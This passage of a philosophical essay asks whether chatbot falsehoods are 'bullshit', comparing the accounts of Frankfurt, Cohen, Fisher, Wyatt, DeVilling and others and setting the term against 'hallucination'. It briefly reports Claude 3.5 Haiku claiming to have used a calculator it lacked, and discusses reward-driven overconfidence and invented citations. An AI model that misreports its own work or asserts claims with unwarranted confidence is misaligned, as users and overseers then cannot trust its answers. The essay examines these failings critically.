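Cohen also offers a test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. The test is to add or remove the word "not" and see whether the sentence becomes any less plausible. "Stillness is the architecture of becoming" sounds about as deep as "Stillness is not the architecture of becoming", and a reader who would accept either hasn't grasped a claim in them. Some good poetry might fail this test too, so Cohen adds that bullshit also can't suggest worthwhile thoughts. He doesn't want to excuse poems just because their authors offer them as poems, since that would make the author's intention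 matter again.

According to an article in Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen had refused to define "clear", and so was open to his own charge of unclarity. Frankfurt also asked how much unclarity it takes to make a text bullshit, and how we can tell a text that is unclear by nature from one that seems absurd only because it is original and complex. But he didn't deny that there could be more than one kind of bullshit. When Cohen called Frankfurt's kind one flower in a lush garden, Frankfurt objected only to the comparison of bullshit to a plant.

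It is easier to rule out a hidden complex thought in a sentence when a computer picked its words at random than when Hegel wrote it. In 2015, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate how profound they found such random sentences, including "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Many participants found them at least somewhat profound. The researchers called the sentences bullshit in Frankfurt's sense because a program had assembled them without any concern for truth. Philosophical critics think this was the wrong account to use, and that it has misled psychologists about why such sentences impress people. They would call the sentences unclarifiable bullshit, in Cohen's sense.

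Pennycook and colleagues held to their view when Craig Dalton later suggested that readers might find real meaning in the sentences. They replied that what makes something bullshit is how it was produced, not how readers interpret it. But the participants saw only the words. They would have had the same reason to admire a sentence if a sincere mystic had written it. And if the program had happened to print "Water boils sooner on a mountain", that sentence would have had the same origin as the others but would have been useless for studying who falls for bullshit. Cohen's account is therefore the better guide to what the experiments measured, though Frankfurt's may describe how the sentences were produced.

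### Clear sentences that are false

The chatbot errors that worry people mostly have a clear meaning. "The cheapest microwave has a quick-start button" is clear, and adding "not" would change what the customer buys. An invented court case has a name, a court and a date, so a lawyer can find out in minutes that it doesn't exist.

Cohen allows that other faults can make a text bullshit. One is gross deficiency in logic or in the use of evidence, and a legal brief that rests on invented cases would qualify. Another is speculation that nobody could ever settle. He borrows an example from David Miller, the claim that everyone now spends much more time thinking about sex than people did a hundred years ago. A single false statement about a microwave has neither fault and may simply be false.

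Chatbots can write obscure bullshit, for example when asked for a mission statement. *The BS-Meter* (2024) looks for features of wording that ChatGPT's text shares with political and workplace bullshit. A method like this may be good at finding inflated prose, but it is less likely to catch a wrong bus time in a short, plain sentence, which could do the reader more harm.

Wyatt defends a broader account of bullshit as a property of text, based on work by the philosopher Florian Cova. On Cova's view, a claim is bullshit if it seems to contribute something interesting to an inquiry but a minimally competent person who looked closely would find that it contributes much less. In one of Cova's cases, a tourist in Nice asks a waiter about a dish on the menu. The waiter says it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", then brings sardines in oil. The name has some relation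 to the dish, and an experienced diner might have guessed what it was, but the name is less informative than it seems.

Wyatt proposes a simpler definition, on which an assertion that somebody offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. ChatGPT's list of nonexistent articles is therefore bullshit, because it didn't help him find real ones, but Claude's useful review isn't. The definition would need rewording for a system that can't make assertions, but the idea doesn't depend on what the system intends.

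Wyatt's definition seems to cover honest mistakes. Suppose a librarian misreads a digit and sends you to the wrong floor. Her directions don't further your search, so they count as bullshit, though most people would say only that she was wrong. The definition can also exclude a human bullshitter's remark if it happens to be helpful. In the University of Kent piece, the philosopher Ethan Landes imagines being bored in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks. To sound clever, he remarks that the village in the background depicts both stasis and change. His companion studies the village and sees that this is true. The remark has furthered her inquiry, so Wyatt would have to say it wasn't bullshit. Yet Landes imagines confessing that he was bullshitting, and his companion would understand what he meant.

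He confesses how he came to say it. Wyatt has a separate definition for this, which says that something is bullshitting if it is carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. That would count the bored visitor if most such remarks are empty. But a chatbot that gives useful answers nine times out of ten wouldn't be bullshitting the tenth time, even if it had made up that answer entirely. We would have to measure the frequency separately for each kind of request, such as requests for citations, and the verdict could then depend on how we sort the requests.

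### Answers that nothing has checked

Fisher locates the problem in how the system arrives at a particular answer. Since she doubts that models are speakers, she looks for a counterpart to bullshitting that doesn't require one. She starts from two differences between a chatbot and the wind. A chatbot's output takes the place of an answer in a conversation, and this is no accident, because people designed the program to respond that way. Her definition is:

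- Mindless bullshitting is issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed that content for truth or falsity.

Propositional content is whatever a sentence presents as true, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The restriction to fact-seeking prompts leaves out bedtime stories about dragons, where nobody wants reliable information. Fisher thinks we should ask whether the system has a verification procedure, instead of whether it cares about truth as a human speaker might.

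Her exchange with ChatGPT about John Major illustrates the idea. In October 2023, ChatGPT described him falling into a pond, which as far as she knew had never happened. In November it denied that there was any record of the fall, and it seemed to her that it had begun to check its answers. She adds in a footnote that it probably had not, because other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts. The second answer could have come from a change in training or from the randomness in how a model picks words. If nothing checked that answer, then by her own definition ChatGPT was still bullshitting in November, even though the answer was correct.

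She describes several ways to end the bullshitting. A program could compare a draft with published sources before showing it to the user, and remove or flag anything that didn't match them. It could recognise factual questions and send them to another system. For example, ChatGPT can pass a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, which computes the answer from their coordinates. A program could also retrieve a statement from a database and pass it on.

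The answer doesn't have to be true for any of these to work. Fisher points out that people who say false things because they believe them aren't bullshitting, even if they formed those beliefs on poor evidence. Likewise, a program that consults an unreliable source has a fault other than bullshitting. She also imagines a model that checks all its drafts and releases only those it has judged false, which would be more like lying.

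### Models that search before they answer

Many chatbots now search the web and write out some reasoning before they reply, so they may often seem to meet Fisher's condition for no longer bullshitting. Suppose Ana asks one when the last bus leaves on Sunday, without pasting in a timetable. It finds the bus company's site, opens the weekday timetable by mistake and tells her ten o'clock. The answer is false, but a friend who made the same mistake wouldn't be bullshitting, and Fisher's verdict that the chatbot isn't either seems right.

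Suppose it finds the Sunday timetable but still tells her eleven because she is sure of it. It has looked at the evidence, but the evidence didn't affect its answer. If any check before answering is enough, this isn't mindless bullshitting. But elsewhere Fisher asks whether available information that would confirm or refute the content constrains what the system outputs. That test is better, because a check is no use if it can't change the answer.

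It is also not enough for the written reasoning to mention a check. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator when it had none, and a chatbot could write "I have confirmed this with the timetable" in the same way. A long answer may also mix claims from the pages it found with claims that had no particular source, so the definition has to apply to each claim separately, and a single reply can be partly bullshit.

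Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word ‘bullshit’ to describe AI’s flaws* reports that false output has decreased in many contexts where models can consult reliable databases, but persists. It mentions a Wired investigation of the search tool Perplexity, headlined "Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine". The number of errors wouldn't settle whether Fisher would agree with that headline, because she would need to know whether the false statements came from pages the tool had consulted or from the model's own continuation of the text.

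The definition is less convincing for answers that don't come from a search. A geography teacher may say from memory that Paris is the capital of France, without checking, and nobody would accuse her of bullshitting. Under the definition, a model that gives the same answer without a search is a mindless bullshitter, because Fisher takes unconstrained next-word generation to involve no assessment of truth. But training may have made the model likely to say "Paris" largely because that is correct, and Haiku had an internal signal that made it more likely to decline to answer when a name was unfamiliar. The speaking clock doesn't check its announcements, but the time still controls them. If the truth can shape statements in this way without a separate check, the lack of a verification procedure doesn't prove that a model is bullshitting.

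A horoscope program raises the opposite difficulty. Suppose a man types in his date of birth and asks whether he will change jobs this year. The program works out where Jupiter was when he was born, looks up the matching entry in an astrologer's handbook and prints "A new position awaits you in the autumn". It has retrieved the answer from an outside source. Since Fisher doesn't require the source to be reliable, the program isn't bullshitting on Fisher's account, although horoscopes are among the first things many people would call bullshit.

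Fisher's comparison with people who have poor evidence doesn't quite cover this case. A man who trusts horoscopes and passes one on to a friend isn't bullshitting, because he believes it. The program has no such belief. We could require the procedure to respond to the facts in question, which astrology fails to do because Jupiter's position doesn't depend on anyone's job prospects. But then the reliability of the source would matter again, and Fisher set that aside. She could also keep her verdict on the program and attribute the bullshit to the astrologer who wrote the handbook. If he didn't care whether the entries were true, the program is passing on his bullshit.

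### A reward that takes no account of accuracy

Bentley DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* looks further back, to the model's training. A chatbot without access to delivery records, asked when a package will arrive, may reply that packages like this usually take three to five business days. DeVilling thinks it answers that way because raters prefer helpful, confident replies to "I don't know". In another of his examples, a model asked for the time in Tokyo says it is 3:47 p.m., and admits only after the user objects that it has no clock.

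On his account, a communicative act is bullshit when its assertive force, meaning how firmly it presents its content as true, depends on the impression it will make on the audience instead of on the evidence for it. He thinks that rewarding a model for tone, fluency and helpfulness makes its output fit this description, whether or not the model has beliefs or intentions. He calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter".

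The reward can explain why the made-up answer sounds so confident. Fisher's definition leaves this unexplained, because a model that checked nothing could just as well hedge everything. DeVilling points out that even a well-calibrated model can mislead by sounding confident. Suppose it answers fifty questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets thirty-five right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it begins every reply with "The answer is", its readers can't tell that 30 per cent of the replies are wrong.

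He proposes a ratio to describe the mismatch:

Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence

A value near 1 means the wording is as firm as the evidence allows, and a much higher value means the answer claims too much. With both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, a model that states a claim as plain fact when its support is 0.6 would score about 1.7. The Bullshit Index does not detect this fault, because it gives a perfect score to a model that asserts whatever it thinks slightly more likely than not. DeVilling admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure support from evidence. He offers the ratio as a goal for training, and his paper has no new experiments.

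He overstates the case when he writes that truth has no effect on the reward in training. His reason is that fluency, helpfulness and tone don't encode truth, but raters do mark down false answers when they recognise them. A model may therefore have learned to be indifferent to truth on some topics, such as microwaves, but not on others, such as capitals.

DeVilling and Fisher can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a model trained only to please is connected to the bus company's database, and its answers about buses always come from there. Its answer to Ana isn't mindless bullshitting by Fisher's definition, but it is bullshit by DeVilling's, because the reward used in training took no account of accuracy. A second model, trained only on answers that experts had checked, might tell her half past nine from memory. That would be bullshitting by Fisher's definition and not by DeVilling's.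 The model's present connection to the timetable matters more to Ana than how it was trained, but someone deciding how to train the next model would learn more from the training.

DeVilling attributes all this to Frankfurt, and says that Frankfurt defined a way of producing speech and not a moral flaw. That goes beyond Frankfurt's essay, which describes a person's lack of concern for truth. DeVilling would need to show that a missing term in a reward is the same kind of thing, rather than something that only has some of the same effects.

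### The people behind the sentence

In his reply to Cohen, Frankfurt said that a person who sincerely repeats bullshit isn't bullshitting, but what he repeats is still bullshit insofar as it originated with someone who didn't care whether it was true. The aide who copies the politician's line about the townspeople into a newsletter is an example. The text is bullshit because of its originator's indifference to truth, so a machine without any attitudes could deliver bullshit, as the horoscope program does if the astrologer made up his entries.

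Hicks, Humphries and Slater use the remark when they argue that ChatGPT is at least a "bullshit machine". On this argument, the bullshitter is the person using it. Their example is a student who has ChatGPT write his essay on the philosophy of science. He doesn't care whether the essay is accurate, or he wouldn't have used a program notorious for making up sources. He does care that it is on topic, and he wants the marker to believe that an interested and attentive person wrote it.

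The argument works well for this student. He presents the text as his own, without regard for its truth and with something to hide, so he is bullshitting on even the strictest version of Frankfurt's account. This is true whatever goes on inside the program, since he would be bullshitting just as much if he had bought the essay from a stranger.

For that reason we learn little from it about ChatGPT in particular. Hicks, Humphries and Slater recognize this and suggest that ChatGPT, unlike a pen, might itself be an originator of bullshit. But if the program is the originator, we again have to ask whether something that can't care can be unconcerned in Frankfurt's sense. The remark about repetition was useful because it seemed to avoid that question.

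The student is also an easy case because he is careless. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for the deadline to appeal a decision about her disability benefit. She cares about the answer, so she asks twice, in different words, and both times the chatbot's answer is sixty days. The real deadline is thirty days, and she misses it. She didn't bullshit anyone, and if she told a neighbour that the deadline was sixty days, she did so sincerely. That leaves the question of who originated the claim.

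The people whose writing the model learned from are poor candidates for the bullshitter. Most of them were probably telling the truth about whatever deadline they were describing, and perhaps none of them ever wrote that this one was sixty days. The raters never saw her question. They may have rewarded confident answers without checking them, but then they were careless about those answers, not this one. The developers didn't write this answer either, and some of them may have worked hard to make such answers accurate.

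The company is a better candidate for the bullshitter, though about a different claim. If it advertises the chatbot as a source of advice about benefits without checking whether the advice is any good, the advertisement is bullshit in the most ordinary sense, because it has an originator with motives. That doesn't make every sentence the chatbot later produces the company's bullshit, just as a publisher who falsely calls an encyclopedia reliable hasn't originated all its mistakes. But the woman relied on the chatbot's sentence partly because of the advertisement, so somebody who didn't care about the truth misled her, even if nobody bullshitted about the deadline itself.

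This won't cover every case. A careful company might test its chatbot, publish the error rate and warn users to check deadlines. If the chatbot still said sixty days, there might be no one behind the sentence who was unconcerned with its truth. A rumour can also become false this way, passing through ten honest people who each mishear it slightly. By Frankfurt's remark, the chatbot's answer would then not be bullshit. Someone who still wants to call it that has to appeal to how the program arrived at the figure.

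Whether a careful user ends up misled also depends on the subject. Landes thinks we can learn from a chatbot's bullshit when the matter is within our "epistemic reach", meaning we could find out the truth ourselves with enough effort. A user can run a piece of code to see if it works, and can judge whether an argument against eating meat is good. The bored visitor's remark about Monet was useful because the painting was there to look at. If he had made up how long he slept last night, his companion could have learned nothing. The appeal deadline is within reach, since the woman could have called the benefits office, but she asked the chatbot so that she wouldn't have to.

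The philosopher Daniel Tigard also separates the output from the bullshitter. According to Ethical Psychology's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025), which reprints the abstract of his paper and summarises it, he thinks recent accounts conclude too quickly that language models bullshit. The output may resemble bullshit because it is produced without concern for truth, but the models don't have the aims that Frankfurt attributes to bullshitters. According to the summary, there may also be no need to interfere where people benefit from a chatbot and nobody is harmed. That is reasonable advice about a chatbot that helps someone rehearse a difficult conversation, but it is harder to apply to the appeal deadline, because the user can't see the harm until it is too late to avoid it.

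### Literal use, new sense or metaphor

Fisher leaves open whether mindless bullshitting and the human kind are two types of the same thing, or whether we speak metaphorically when we say that a model bullshits. She also mentions that her definition may work for people too, in which case we never needed to refer to mental states to define bullshit. She thinks the answer depends on what each choice would help us explain. Grouping the two together makes sense if the danger of bullshit comes entirely from claims that nothing has tested for truth, but not if it comes from the character of people who bullshit.

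Cohen uses the word "bullshit" literally. The dictionary has long listed "nonsense" as one of its meanings, and a page of nonsense is bullshit in that sense whether a professor or a program wrote it. The student's essay is literally bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because a person uses it to bullshit.

Fisher's use looks more like a new sense. The word "killer", which Cohen brings up for another purpose, already covers whatever tends to kill, so a weed-killer is literally a killer though it has no intentions. "Bullshitter" could come to work the same way. At present, if someone tells you that your colleague was bullshitting, you will assume that he could have done better and perhaps that he owes you an apology. Neither conclusion follows when a program has skipped a check, though you shouldn't rely on its answer, and a check might help. A word that supports such different conclusions in the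 two cases has two senses, even if they are closely related, and Fisher defines the second one separately.

*When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* treats the word as closer to a metaphor. Its author thinks it is a category error to say that models literally bullshit, and claims only that some behave as if they were bullshitting. He asked two chatbots what happened to Gaul if Rome conquered Julius Caesar. ChatGPT tended to point out that Caesar was a Roman, while DeepSeek more often just explained how Gaul became part of the empire. He also corrected dates in their answers to see whether they changed the rest of the explanation to match. He published no scores, and both products have changed since, so this is weak evidence about which is worse. But he reasonably demands that anyone who uses the word for its "moral heat" name the behaviour that justifies it.

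### "Bullshit" and "hallucination"

The usual alternative, "hallucination," has problems as well. In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater recall Macbeth, whose sight normally represents the world but goes wrong when he sees a floating dagger. They think nothing comparable goes wrong when ChatGPT invents a court case, because it was never trying to represent the world. Landes similarly objects that the word makes a false answer sound like a defect, when the system is doing what its makers designed it to do. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), a column in the college newspaper The Bachelor, criticizes the word for suggesting a process of perceiving or thinking that occasionally malfunctions.

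These objections assume that "hallucination" keeps its medical meaning, but its technical meaning can imply much less. In a passage that Wyatt quotes, OpenAI defines hallucinations as "instances where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true", which implies nothing about perception. Hallucination in this sense also covers a different set of answers from bullshit. A citation that a model made up and that happens to exist isn't a hallucination in OpenAI's sense, but it could be bullshit in Frankfurt's or Fisher's. A wrong time copied faithfully from an out-of-date timetable could be a hallucination and not bullshit. "Hallucination" is therefore useful to a company that wants to count errors, while a user who wants to know whether she was merely lucky to get a true answer needs something like "bullshit".

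Hicks, Humphries and Slater also think that speaking as though the program were an agent may shift blame away from its makers and users. They make this point against "hallucination", but it applies at least as strongly to "bullshitting". A bullshitter is at fault, whereas someone who hallucinates usually can't help it, so saying that a chatbot bullshits makes the chatbot sound responsible. "Bullshit machine" is better in this respect, since people tend to ask who built a machine and who decided to use it.

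Calling the output a defect needn't excuse the makers either. When a car's brakes fail, we hold the manufacturer responsible precisely because the car is defective. If a false answer shows the system working as designed, the designers are even more responsible. So calling the output a defect or bullshit doesn't settle who is to blame. The lawyer who filed the invented cases in 2023 could have told the judge that ChatGPT had hallucinated them or that it had bullshitted him. Either way, he would have been describing something ChatGPT did and leaving out his own failure to look the cases up.
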